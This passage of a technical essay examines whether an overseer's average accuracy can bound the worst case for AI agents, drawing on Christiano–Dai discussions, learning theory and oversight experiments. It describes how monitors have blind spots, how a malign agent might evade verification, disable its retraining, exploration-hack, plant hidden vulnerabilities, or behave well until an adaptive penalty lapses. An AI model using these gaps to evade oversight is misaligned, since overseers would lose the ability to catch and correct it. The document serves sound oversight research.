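Dai asked how anyone would establish the first step, since training might move the agent into a region where no learnable model can verify it any longer. The current agent would still have half the weight, but the average error would no longer be low. Christiano agreed that this needs an argument, and thought that designing any technique for worst-case performance includes showing that the overseer's job is not too hard. Without that requirement, he thought, the problem would not be frightening, and ordinary adversarial training would probably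 solve it.

If the distribution puts half its weight on the current agent, an overseer that does well on average must also do well on that agent. The harder problem is that the overseer may not do well on average.

### What different distributions support

The table compares several averages that developers might report. The figures assume an average error of 2%, with all cases of the same kind equally likely.

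| What the average covers | Weight on the case that matters | What follows for that case |
|---|---|---|
| A population of 10,000 agents | 0.0001 | No bound for the agent in use |
| A suite of 50 models with planted faults | 0 | No bound, unless the agent's fault resembles the planted ones |
| Tasks that the agent meets in use | 0 for a task it has not yet met | No bound for a new kind of task |
| 10,000 subquestions from one check | 0.0001 for a decisive subquestion | A may always get that subquestion wrong |
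| Half verification of the current agent, half other tasks | 0.5 | Miss rate of at most 4% |
| Verification of the current agent alone | 1 | Miss rate of at most 2% |

An average over a broad population of agents is useful to someone who will use many agents and can replace the bad ones, such as a company that trains a small classifier for each customer. It is a poor guide for a developer about to deploy a single powerful agent.

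With a test suite, developers know the right answers because they planted the faults, so they can measure the overseer's miss rate instead of inferring it. Suppose the 50 models have ten kinds of fault, with five models for each kind. If the overseer misses 2% on average, it misses at most 20% within any one kind. To apply this bound to a new agent, developers have to assume that its failure belongs to one of the ten kinds and is about as easy to find as the planted examples. There is some reason to doubt this, because people can only plant faults they have thought of, and an overseer's designers will probably have thought of the same ones.

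When the overseer verifies only the current agent, the average runs only over the random choices the overseer makes as it works. The guarantee then doesn't depend on other agents being similar to this one, but there are no known correct answers to check the overseer's verdicts against. It seems hard to have both known answers and a guarantee specific to this agent, because an average becomes harder to measure as it concentrates on an agent whose condition nobody knows.

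Averages over tasks have a different limitation. When the overseer grades what the agent does in use, the average gives the most weight to the situations that occur most often. All the grades can be correct even if the agent would turn malign in a rare situation that never came up.

Christiano's plan also uses averages over tasks, and it defines the task distributions backwards from the last agent, which trains on the tasks that people care about. Each earlier agent trains on the subquestions that arise when amplification evaluates a random task from the next agent's distribution or certifies that the next agent is benign. This keeps the training relevant to the overseer's job. However, the average is over the earlier agent's answers to subquestions, and a verdict on the next agent may depend heavily on a few of them.

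Dai pointed out that the last agent may be a superintelligent AI facing tasks that nobody can foresee today. He did not know how to define a distribution that covers those tasks without also covering many that nobody cares about.

Suppose developers choose a very broad distribution, and the tasks that turn out to matter have a total weight of one in 1,000. An agent with an average error of 2% could then fail at all of them. To guarantee an error of at most 10% on those tasks, the developers need an average error of at most 0.01%. A narrower distribution that included those tasks would have a smaller ratio w, but one that left them out would give no bound on the error there.

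Christiano planned for developers to collect the problems that the agent meets and keep training on them, rather than guess the tasks in advance. Performance might drop for a while whenever the problems changed, but he added that competing AI systems would generally face the same difficulty. That is a good answer to concerns about competition, but it works only in a low-stakes setting because, as Christiano acknowledged, corrective training generally comes too late for catastrophic failures.

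### Can a guarantee hold for every group at once?

Statisticians have asked whether a cleverer method could turn a good average into a guarantee for each individual, or at least for each group. Much of this work concerns conformal prediction, a way of adding reliable ranges to the predictions of any model. The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Train a model on half of the data.
2. Apply it to the other half and record how far each prediction is from the truth.
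3. Find the distance that about 95% of these errors do not exceed.
4. For a new case, add and subtract that distance from the model's prediction.

The ranges contain the truth at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. But this rate is an average over cases, so it can be lower for some kinds of cases.

A 95% guarantee for every individual patient, whatever the underlying distribution, cannot be useful. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact measurements have probability zero. This is because, without further assumptions, nobody can rule out a sudden change in how the drug works at exactly those measurements, where there are no earlier patients to learn from.

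*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean, the average outcome at one exact point, that are similar to those for ranges. An agent's miss rate is a conditional mean. If each run counts as 1 when the overseer misses the failure and 0 when it does not, the miss rate m(b) is the mean for agent b. When agents vary continuously, tests on other agents can't usefully bound m(b) unless there is some reason to think that similar agents have similar miss rates.

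Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. The bound for groups shows that using 99.5% ranges for everyone is enough, because if the overall error rate is 0.5%, the rate in any such group is at most 0.5%/0.1 = 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that any method that works for all distributions must give ranges about as wide as these on average, apart from minor gains from occasionally returning an empty range at random.

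The simple solution widens the ranges by an amount that depends on how common large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99.5% ranges are about 43% wider than 95% ranges. Protecting every group that makes up at least 0.1% of the population requires ranges slightly more than twice as wide as the 95% ranges. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the ranges can need to be far wider.

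If an overseer's designers don't know which groups it does badly on, they can lower its miss rate for every group by having it report a failure on weaker evidence, but it would then raise more false alarms.

Developers can do better if they decide beforehand which groups matter. Barber and colleagues describe a method that finds the necessary distance for each group separately, then gives a new patient the largest distance among the patient's groups. Whether the resulting ranges are narrow enough to be useful depends on how complex the class of groups is relative to the amount of data.

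The VC dimension measures how complex the collection of groups is. It is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups of the form "everyone within some distance of a given patient", the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements per patient. The method gives nearly the best possible ranges of its kind when the VC dimension is small compared with n, the number of earlier cases. When the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, the proof rules out anything essentially better than the simple solution.

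Suppose an overseer's designers have examined 100 agents thoroughly and want a guarantee for every group of similar agents. If they describe each agent by 201 or more numbers, the groups are too complicated for 100 examples to support that guarantee. A neural network has billions of parameters. The designers could instead describe agents by a few features, such as size and training method, but a new agent would then be grouped with agents that differ from it in almost every other way.

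### Guarantees for many groups

Multicalibration offers guarantees for a large class of overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent unfair predictions. It applies to predictors that report probabilities, which are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 10% of the cases they give a probability of 10%.

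Calibration over a whole group can hide unfairness within it. Suppose a bank gives every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The figures are right on average, but too low for the members who are likely to repay. A multicalibrated predictor must be calibrated, to within an error α, on every group in a specified class. If those members form one of these groups, the predictor's figures must also be right on average for them, to within that error.

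The algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group and a predicted value for which the predictions are too high or too low. It corrects those predictions and searches again, until it finds no violation larger than α. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this takes a limited number of steps and barely reduces overall accuracy.

The number of labelled examples the method needs grows with log|C| / γ^(3/2), where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 1,000 groups to a million only doubles the number of examples, but reducing the smallest group from 10% of the population to 0.1% multiplies it by 1,000. The time needed to search for violations grows in general in proportion to the number of groups, and under standard cryptographic assumptions it must grow at least as fast as some power of that number.

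Multicalibrating an overseer could give a much stronger guarantee than the bound ε/D(G). An average miss rate of 2% doesn't limit the miss rate in a group that makes up 1% of all agents. If that group is in the class used for multicalibration, however, the overseer's reported probabilities are right on average within it. The algorithm would remove large blind spots that an available test can identify. For example, if 30% of the agents in the group have a failure and the overseer gives all of them a probability of 1%, the algorithm will find and correct the error.

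Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that a small sample can't support a guarantee for every possible subpopulation, because that would essentially require perfect predictions. A single agent is the smallest possible subpopulation. A failure may also be obscure because no test in the class can pick out the agents that have it. Finally, an overseer can be calibrated and still not know which agents are malign. If one in ten agents in a group is malign and the overseer gives each a 10% probability of being malign, it meets the calibration requirement on that group but can't tell the malign agents from the others.

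### An average over everything

Another way to deal with unforeseen cases is to average over a distribution that gives some weight to all of them, such as the universal distribution from complexity theory. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A very short program can print a string of a million zeros, but printing a string of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program of about a million bits. The universal distribution gives x a weight of U(x) = 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

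Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that any algorithm that always halts is as slow on average under the universal distribution as it is in the worst case, up to a constant factor. In their example, the sorting method Quicksort, the average running time grows as n log n if all orders of a list of n items are equally likely, but the worst case grows as n². The worst case typically occurs when the list is already sorted or nearly sorted. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight, and the average under it also grows as n².

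The blog post *When Average Case is the Worst Case* (2004) gives the idea in a sentence: if the worst inputs are few, they have a short description and therefore a large weight. The proof goes as follows:

1. For each length n, a program can find the first input on which the algorithm is slowest, simply by trying them all.
2. Let P be a distribution that puts all its weight for length n on that input. P has a short program, which consists mostly of the algorithm itself.
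3. The universal distribution gives every input at least 1/c of the weight that P gives it, and c does not depend on n.
4. The slowest input therefore has at least 1/c of the weight for its length, so the average running time is at least 1/c of the worst.

The constant c is another instance of the ratio w. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, c is at most 2^(K(P) + a constant) for every distribution P that a program can compute. In principle this answers Dai's worry, because an average error of ε under the universal distribution would then bound the error under every such P, including distributions of tasks that nobody has foreseen.

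In practice the constant c is far too large, because it doubles with every bit in the description of P. For a distribution that takes 100 bits to describe (about 13 characters of text), c is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. To guarantee an error below 10% on that distribution, the overseer's average error would have to be below about 10⁻³¹.

A single agent also has little weight in the average, even if the programming language already contains the training code and all the data. A program then only has to specify a 32-bit random seed to reproduce the agent exactly, but the agent's weight is still only about one in four billion. An average miss rate above that implies nothing about the agent.

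The survey *Average-Case Complexity* presents a version of the theorem for mistakes instead of running time. Suppose some program can solve a yes-or-no problem correctly, however slowly, and a fast algorithm for the same problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n under the universal distribution. If the fast algorithm errs on any input of length n, then "the first input of length n on which the algorithm errs" is a short description of one such input, which therefore has a weight of at least 1/(n(log n)²), up to a constant factor. For large n, this exceeds the total permitted error. The algorithm therefore makes no mistakes beyond a certain input length, and a short list of corrections fixes any mistakes on shorter inputs.

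This derives a worst-case guarantee from an average-case one, by the same reasoning as ε/D(b). The algorithm can't always get a case wrong if that case's weight exceeds the total error. Applying this to an overseer would require a program that correctly recognises malign failures, though the program could take longer than the age of the universe to run. Without such a program, a computer can't use the description "the first agent whose failure the overseer misses", and the missed agent may have hardly any weight.

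No program can compute the universal distribution exactly, so developers can't draw test cases from it. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) studied a version that counts only programs with limited running time. Under certain assumptions about which problems are hard, a fast program can sample from this version, and the version dominates every other distribution a fast program can sample.

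They also worked out how slow the worst case can be for problems that are easy on average under all such distributions. The extra time needed for an input x depends on its computational depth, which is roughly how many more bits it takes to describe x if the program has to run quickly. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) presents a variant of this result that needs no unproven assumptions. Good average performance rules out a very bad worst case for inputs of low depth, but trained networks may not have low depth. The code and data that produce a network can be a fairly compact description of it, but the training takes an enormous amount of computation, and a description that works quickly may have to list the network's weights one by one.

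## Does testing the current agent repeatedly close the gap?

Giving the current agent half the weight ties the overseer's average to the agent that matters, but training keeps changing that agent. Over 10,000 training steps, the overseer has to verify 10,000 slightly different agents, and the developers will release only one. Christiano therefore preferred to state the guarantee for a sequence of agents. He also proposed stopping at a promising agent and testing it many more times. The extra tests help a great deal if each has a fresh chance of success, but very little if they all fail in the same way.

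### Verifying a sequence of agents

In the online version, the overseer trains by verifying that the agent at step 0 is benign, then the agent at step 1, and so on. Online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies such series of tasks, does not assume that the cases come from a fixed distribution. The learner answers each case, gets feedback and updates before the next one.

Online guarantees bound regret, which is how much worse the learner does over the whole series than the best single model in a comparison class. If A_t is the learner at step t and x_t is the case it meets, then

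regret = Σ L(A_t, x_t) − min Σ L(M, x_t),

where both sums run over all T steps and the minimum is over the models M in the comparison class. A typical bound grows in proportion to √T. If it equals √T, the learner can make up to 1,000 more errors than the best model over a million cases, and up to 10,000 more over 100 million. The total keeps rising, but the average excess falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

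The bound holds however the agent changes during training, which is why Christiano wanted it. But it only compares the learner with models in the class, so the argument still requires the class to contain a good verifier, and now a single model has to do well on the entire series. To show that such a model exists, Christiano hoped to rely partly on concrete tasks that do not get harder as the agents become more sophisticated, since developers can check in advance that their models do these well. He would also assume that the models can do something impactful in the world, and argue that doing it safely is not much harder. He did not expect the argument to be very formal.

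Dai also asked where the feedback would come from, since nobody can tell the overseer whether the agent really was benign. In Christiano's scheme the learner is A, the model that answers the overseer's subquestions. Amplify(A) evaluates a random sample of those answers, and A learns from the errors it finds. Evaluating only one answer in ten keeps the amount of evaluation manageable but makes the bound on regret ten times as large. The bound also covers only the errors that Amplify(A) recognises, so if Amplify(A) wrongly approves A's answers to some kind of subquestion, those errors never count towards the regret.

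Dai also worried about the size of the comparison class. He had found a bound of 2√(d·log(d)·T), which is astronomically large if d is the number of possible models. Christiano replied that d stands for two different quantities in this formula. If N is the number of models and K is the number of options the learner may have to try before it gets a useful signal, the bound is roughly 2√(K·ln(N)·T). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models and K = 2, about 55 million evaluated cases bring the average regret down to 1%. If K were also 2¹⁰⁰⁰, no feasible amount of training would be enough. Christiano expected K to be manageable because Amplify(A) can demonstrate a good answer, so A doesn't have to find one by trial and error. He thought developers would find out in practice whether this works, without a proof.

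There is a well-known precedent for training on the cases that a learner itself brings about. Suppose a model learns to drive by copying an expert. Its first mistake can take it to a part of the road where the expert never was, so it makes more mistakes there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with a method called DAgger:

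1. Train a model on the expert's own driving.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new model, and repeat from step 2.

A model trained only to copy the expert, with an error rate of ε in situations the expert encounters, can incur up to T²ε more loss than the expert over T steps. If the error rate is ε in situations the model itself encounters, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, these limits are 100 and 0.1u. The second limit is much lower when u is small, but if the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, which makes the two limits equal.

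### What "most steps" allows

Christiano hoped that if the overseer kept failing to find an input on which the agent behaved malignly, he could conclude that the agent was benign at most steps. Dai asked what "most" meant and why it was good enough.

An average miss rate of 1% over 10,000 checkpoints could mean that the overseer misses one failure in a hundred at every checkpoint, or that it misses every failure at 100 checkpoints and none at the others. Those 100 checkpoints could all come at the end of training, when the agent is most capable and developers are most likely to choose a checkpoint to release.

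The guarantee for DAgger has the same limitation. Ross and colleagues proved it for the best model in the sequence and for one picked uniformly at random, but not for the last one. Developers could also pick a checkpoint at random, and the overseer's expected miss rate on it would be 1%, but they would usually get a partly trained agent. If they picked at random from the last 1,000 checkpoints, the expected miss rate could be 10%, because all 100 misses might fall there. Finding the best checkpoint is harder for an overseer's developers than for DAgger's users, who can test each model against the expert's answers.

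Christiano's remedy was to freeze an agent that seems fine and run the verification for much longer, so that the series consists of the same agent repeated. A regret bound applies to any series, including this one. If the comparison class contains a model that reliably verifies the frozen agent, the learner's average performance on that agent must therefore approach that model's.

He added that an agent will probably have some chance of behaving malignly on any given input because its outputs are partly random. So developers would need another safeguard anyway, such as combining several agents, to make each decision reliable enough.

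### Repeated tests and blind spots

Christiano argued that average performance is adequate for testing robustness because the overseer can repeat the test. A 10% failure rate means that 10% of the tests fail, which is very different from the agent failing on 10% of its inputs. He said the "magic" of a solution to robustness is that it would turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

The argument is sound if 10% is the miss rate for this particular agent and the tests are independent. The probability that all three tests miss the failure is then 0.1³, or 0.1%. But a 10% average over many faulty agents can also come from a blind spot. Suppose the overseer always misses the failures of 5% of the agents and misses the failures of the rest 5.26% of the time. The average miss rate for one test is still 10%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.10.

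| Number of tests | Average missed by all tests, if every agent has a miss rate of 10% | Average missed by all tests, with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, repeated testing cannot bring the average miss rate below 5%. The second test removes nearly half of the remaining misses, and later tests remove almost none. More generally, if miss rates differ between agents, the average after several tests is always higher than it would be if every agent had the overall average miss rate.

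Developers who have a collection of agents with known faults can tell these cases apart by retesting the agents that passed the first test. The second test will miss 10% of them if every agent has a 10% miss rate, but 53% if the test has the blind spot. This check takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it only reveals blind spots for the kinds of fault in the collection.

Repeating a test helps only with mistakes that vary from one run to the next. An overseer that makes no random choices, for example, would return the same verdict each time. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that taking enough samples can overcome noise in human judges' answers, but that an oversight method also has to be robust to questions on which people are systematically wrong.

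Using different models as judges is an obvious way to vary the mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much variety this brings. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their individual error rates were between 28% and 36%. If the errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one pair that all nine judges got wrong, but there were 51 (5.1%).

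Kohli summarised the overlap with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that J correlated judges are worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The figure hardly changed with different prompts, more random sampling or step-by-step reasoning. Agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9% of those.

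The correct answers in this experiment were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be on questions where people disagree too. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Other work supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging the judges' scores can suppress mistakes that differ between judges but not mistakes they all share.

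These judges read short texts, whereas an overseer would search for inputs that make an agent misbehave. Two searches can explore different inputs, so their misses may overlap less than the judges' do. But training has selected the agent in use for the overseer's approval, so it is not a typical faulty agent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Even if a blind spot covers only 5% of faulty agents, the chance that it covers the one that passed every test may be much higher.

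Christiano's overseer has an advantage over the one in the table because it keeps learning between tests. A failure it misses today is a permanent blind spot only if no learnable verifier could find it or the feedback never reveals the miss. The feedback is the weaker point. A successful search gives the developers an input they can run and examine, but after a failed search they can't tell whether there was anything to find. Amplify(A) may also have the same blind spot and give good marks to the subquestions that went wrong.

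### The dispute over unspent regret

Dai first hoped to use up nearly all of the regret bound during training. If total regret can never exceed some limit and the learner gets close to that limit before deployment, it can make almost no excess errors afterward, however much its inputs change. Christiano accepted the logic but thought the plan extremely infeasible. Developers do not know the exact limit, and to reach it they would need adversarial training that finds every mistake the model can make.

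Dai replied that without this the bound can't support repeated testing either. If the learner's regret is 1,000 below the limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and still satisfy the bound, so nobody could run a test a few times and conclude that at least one answer is probably right.

Christiano agreed that there could be 1,000 bad results in a row. To guarantee a good one, developers would need to run the test 1,001 times, which would still probably be a tiny fraction of the training. The example below assumes that the best verifier in the class makes no errors:

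1. The limit on regret is 5√T. After a million training cases it is 5,000.
2. The learner has made 4,000 errors so far, so the bound allows 1,000 more.
3. The developers freeze the agent and keep testing it. The limit rises slightly with each test, by about 2.5 in total over the next 1,000.
4. If the learner got the next 1,003 tests wrong, its total would exceed the limit, so it must get at least one of them right.

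A single correct result is enough here because the overseer needs to find only one bad input, so Christiano's answer is stronger than it may first appear. His reasoning would not work if the developers had to know which of 1,003 conflicting answers was right.

The guarantee still depends on knowing the limit, the errors so far and the performance of the best verifier, and in practice developers know none of these exactly. Bounds for neural networks are mostly informal, and the error total includes only errors that the feedback detects. A run of 1,003 clean tests is therefore reassuring to the extent that developers already believe that a learnable verifier exists and that the feedback is good.

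Dai then asked about the period after deployment. If some of the agents need human feedback for training, and there is too little of it to use up their regret, a change in conditions could trigger the remaining errors at any time. AI systems may think so much faster than people that developers would have to either wait for human feedback and lose to competitors or continue without it.

Christiano conceded this and said it holds for any machine learning system, although an unaligned system can get its new training data directly from the world. He had also acknowledged that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until it trains on corrective data. He was fairly optimistic that amplification could either break every question into pieces so simple that what the lowest-level agent learns from people would carry over to any situation, or remove people from the process altogether.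 He put the chance of one or the other at more than 50%, assuming iterated amplification works at all. He thought it unclear whether anything formal could be proved if neither is possible.

### When an average is enough

None of this matters much in a low-stakes setting, because developers can let the agent make mistakes and train it on them. Christiano made the idea precise in 2021 with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome. The second, k, is the delay, measured as the number of decisions the agent makes before the developers can retrain it on what has happened. The aim is for the agent to lose at most O(ρk√T) in value over T decisions, compared with an aligned agent, where O means "up to a constant factor".

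The argument for this bound works by blaming each decision for its own lasting effects:

1. Let V_t(y) be the expected total value if the agent outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way at every later step.
2. Let y_t be the agent's actual output and y*_t the aligned one. Since V_t already assumes aligned behaviour from step t + 1 onwards, V_t(y_t) equals V_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}).
3. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total loss is the sum of V_t(y*_t) − V_t(y_t) over all steps. Each term is at most ρ.
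4. This sum is the agent's regret compared with an aligned model. For simple (convex) learning problems, standard gradient descent keeps it within O(ρk√T).

With a constant factor of 1, a million decisions and a delay of 100 decisions, the bound is ρ × 100 × 1,000, or the damage done by 100,000 of the worst possible decisions. If the worst decision costs $1,000, the agent loses at most $100 million in total, or $100 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound per decision falls to $10. If retraining takes 1,000 decisions instead of 100, the bound for a million decisions is $1 billion, which is no better than assuming that every decision is the worst possible.

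The term ρ captures irreversible harm, as u does in the analysis of DAgger. An agent that can disable its own retraining can cause a loss that later aligned behaviour cannot make up for, so ρ is enormous. If the worst decision is a catastrophe, a guarantee of no more than 100,000 such decisions is worthless.

The bound has limits even in a low-stakes setting. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their learning problems are not convex. Christiano argued informally that gradient descent should still do about as well as the best model it can find. He also argued that any satisfactory plan must show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Developers also have to train on estimates of V_t, because nobody can compute it exactly. Small harms can also add up. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small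 steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people can't understand what each step is for.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours, produces something like a research paper, and is then reset. It trains through debate, both before and during deployment. Before the company uses the paper, a separately trained checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

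Their version of the bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), has an extra term, ρε′T, because debate training leaves a fraction ε′ of answers wrong. With ε′ = 0.1% and ρ = $1,000, this term adds $1 per decision, and more training does not reduce it. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run.

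Whether repeated testing closes the gap depends on how errors cluster within runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 100 bad actions in the hundredth has the same error rate, and its chance of sabotage is 1% per run. Errors can cluster this way even when runs are isolated from one another, which Buhl and colleagues note the argument requires. They also note that copies of the same system might manage to coordinate without communicating.

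Training may also fail to correct errors because of exploration hacking, in which a model never tries some strategies that would earn a high reward, so training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not know of a robust way to rule this out. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that it fails in high-stakes settings, where developers can't wait for training to correct mistakes. One option they suggest for those settings is to run the same kind of training on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out.

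### Learning when mistakes are irreparable

Most online learning methods essentially try everything and see what works. Their regret can grow as √T because each mistake does little harm. If an agent makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds and each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of avoiding one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied agents that can ask a mentor what to do. Each round's score is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the scores is the chance of avoiding it throughout. Plaut et al. require the agent's total regret, compared with the mentor, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks for help also approaches zero.

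In general this is impossible. The proof divides the range of inputs into so many sections that the agent never asks the mentor about most of them, and it makes the right action in each section independent of the right action in the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. In one version of this example, an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, and each wrong action has on average an eight-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe. The agent takes about half a million wrong actions, so it has only a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor never causes one.

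The result becomes positive if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn. The agent also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: an action that the mentor took in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. In their example, a doctor who can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably also ignore a 3.1 mm one that matches it in density and location. The algorithm does the following in each round:

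1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation, and uses the answer to update its learned policy.
2. Otherwise, the learned policy proposes an action.
3. If the situation is far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took that action, the agent asks for help.
4. If there is a close match, the agent takes the proposed action.

Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking for help limits how harmful each one can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that both regret and the rate of asking for help then approach zero.

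However, progress can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, then after T rounds the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1, a million rounds give a regret of 0.01 and require 100,000 questions. With n = 10, they give a regret of about 0.5 and require 720,000 questions, and reaching a regret of 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is an unsolved problem for complex inputs.

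Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where actions have permanent effects. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, where one leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help.

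The example also shows a weakness in the usual definition of regret, which measures the comparison model's performance in the situations the learner reached. After the wrong choice, every action is equally bad, so the learner adds no further regret. The extended guarantee avoids this problem by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts in the same situation but then faces the results of their own actions.

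These are worst-case results, which an average over a fixed distribution can't provide. Applying them to amplified oversight shifts the problem to making the mentor safe. If Amplify(A) is the mentor, the agent learns to be about as safe as Amplify(A), including in its blind spots. The proofs also assume that the agent follows the algorithm, but a learned agent that has become malign might not ask for help when it should.

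### Holding the failure rate to a target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a way to control an agent's long-run failure rate without a mentor. In their method, calibrated collective oversight, a strong agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers scores each action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

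(usefulness to the agent) − λ × (penalty),

where λ sets the degree of caution. After each step it observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a complete failure and 0 for a safe action, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the target failure rate and η is the step size.

The average loss over t steps is at most α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1)/t, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ_max is large enough to make the system always choose the default. With a target of α = 10%, η = 0.3, λ₀ = 0 and λ_max = 3, the failure rate is at most 13.7% after 300 steps and 10.1% after 10,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

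Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough one. A weaker model reviewed each patch ten times. With a 10% target, the system chose a patch with a planted vulnerability for 9.7% of the problems, compared with 55% without oversight. It solved 15.3% of the problems, compared with 29% without oversight and 12% when it always chose the default. In a text-based game with ethical choices, the violation rate was 10.9% with the same target.

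This is good evidence that the method can hold a failure rate near its target, but the target does not limit the chance of failure at any one step. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.27 and each safe step lowers it by 0.03, so nine safe steps cancel one failure. From λ = 1, 34 safe steps in a row remove the penalty. An agent that behaved well for long enough could therefore take a harmful action when the system gave the overseers' concerns no weight.

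The proof also fails if all the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default. It assumes that every action other than the default has some penalty, but this action's penalty is zero, so no value of λ will rule it out.

The method requires a safe default and feedback on its failures. Bounded delays and random errors in the reported losses weaken the guarantee only slightly. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend using it alongside monitoring of individual actions. In the software test, 29 of 300 patches were vulnerable, a rate of 9.7%. The rate would have been the same whether those 29 patches went into minor scripts or into the code that checks passwords.

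## Does average accuracy survive when a task is split into sub-questions?

Amplify(A) combines many answers from A in each test it runs. Christiano's argument assumes that Amplify(A) works well if the average call to A does. He says amplification has to be set up to make this true, so it might not hold for a particular way of splitting tasks.

### How errors add up

Suppose one check makes N calls to A, and A gets a fraction ε of them wrong on average. Each check then contains Nε wrong answers on average. Since a check that goes wrong anywhere contains at least one wrong answer, the share of such checks is at most Nε, a limit known as the union bound. With 1,000 calls per check and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 100%, so every check could contain an error.

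For the same average error, the actual share of affected checks depends on how A's errors are distributed across checks. If every check contains exactly one wrong answer, all the checks are affected. If the errors are independent, 63% are. If A gets everything wrong in one check out of 1,000 and nothing wrong in the rest, only 0.1% are.

A wrong answer matters more in some checks than in others. An overseer can tolerate several mistakes when weighing many pieces of evidence, but none when every step of a proof has to be right. A single answer may also decide the verdict even though it counts for only a thousandth of the average.

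Errors can also compound from one round of amplification to the next. If each overseer makes ten calls, a single wrong answer makes the result wrong, and distillation copies the overseer's mistakes, an error rate of 0.01% can grow to 0.1%, then 1%, then 10% over three rounds.

### One mistake among 8,000 numbers

Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, gives an example in which one mistake ruins the answer and training almost never reveals it. An AI system has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The overseer trains it as follows:

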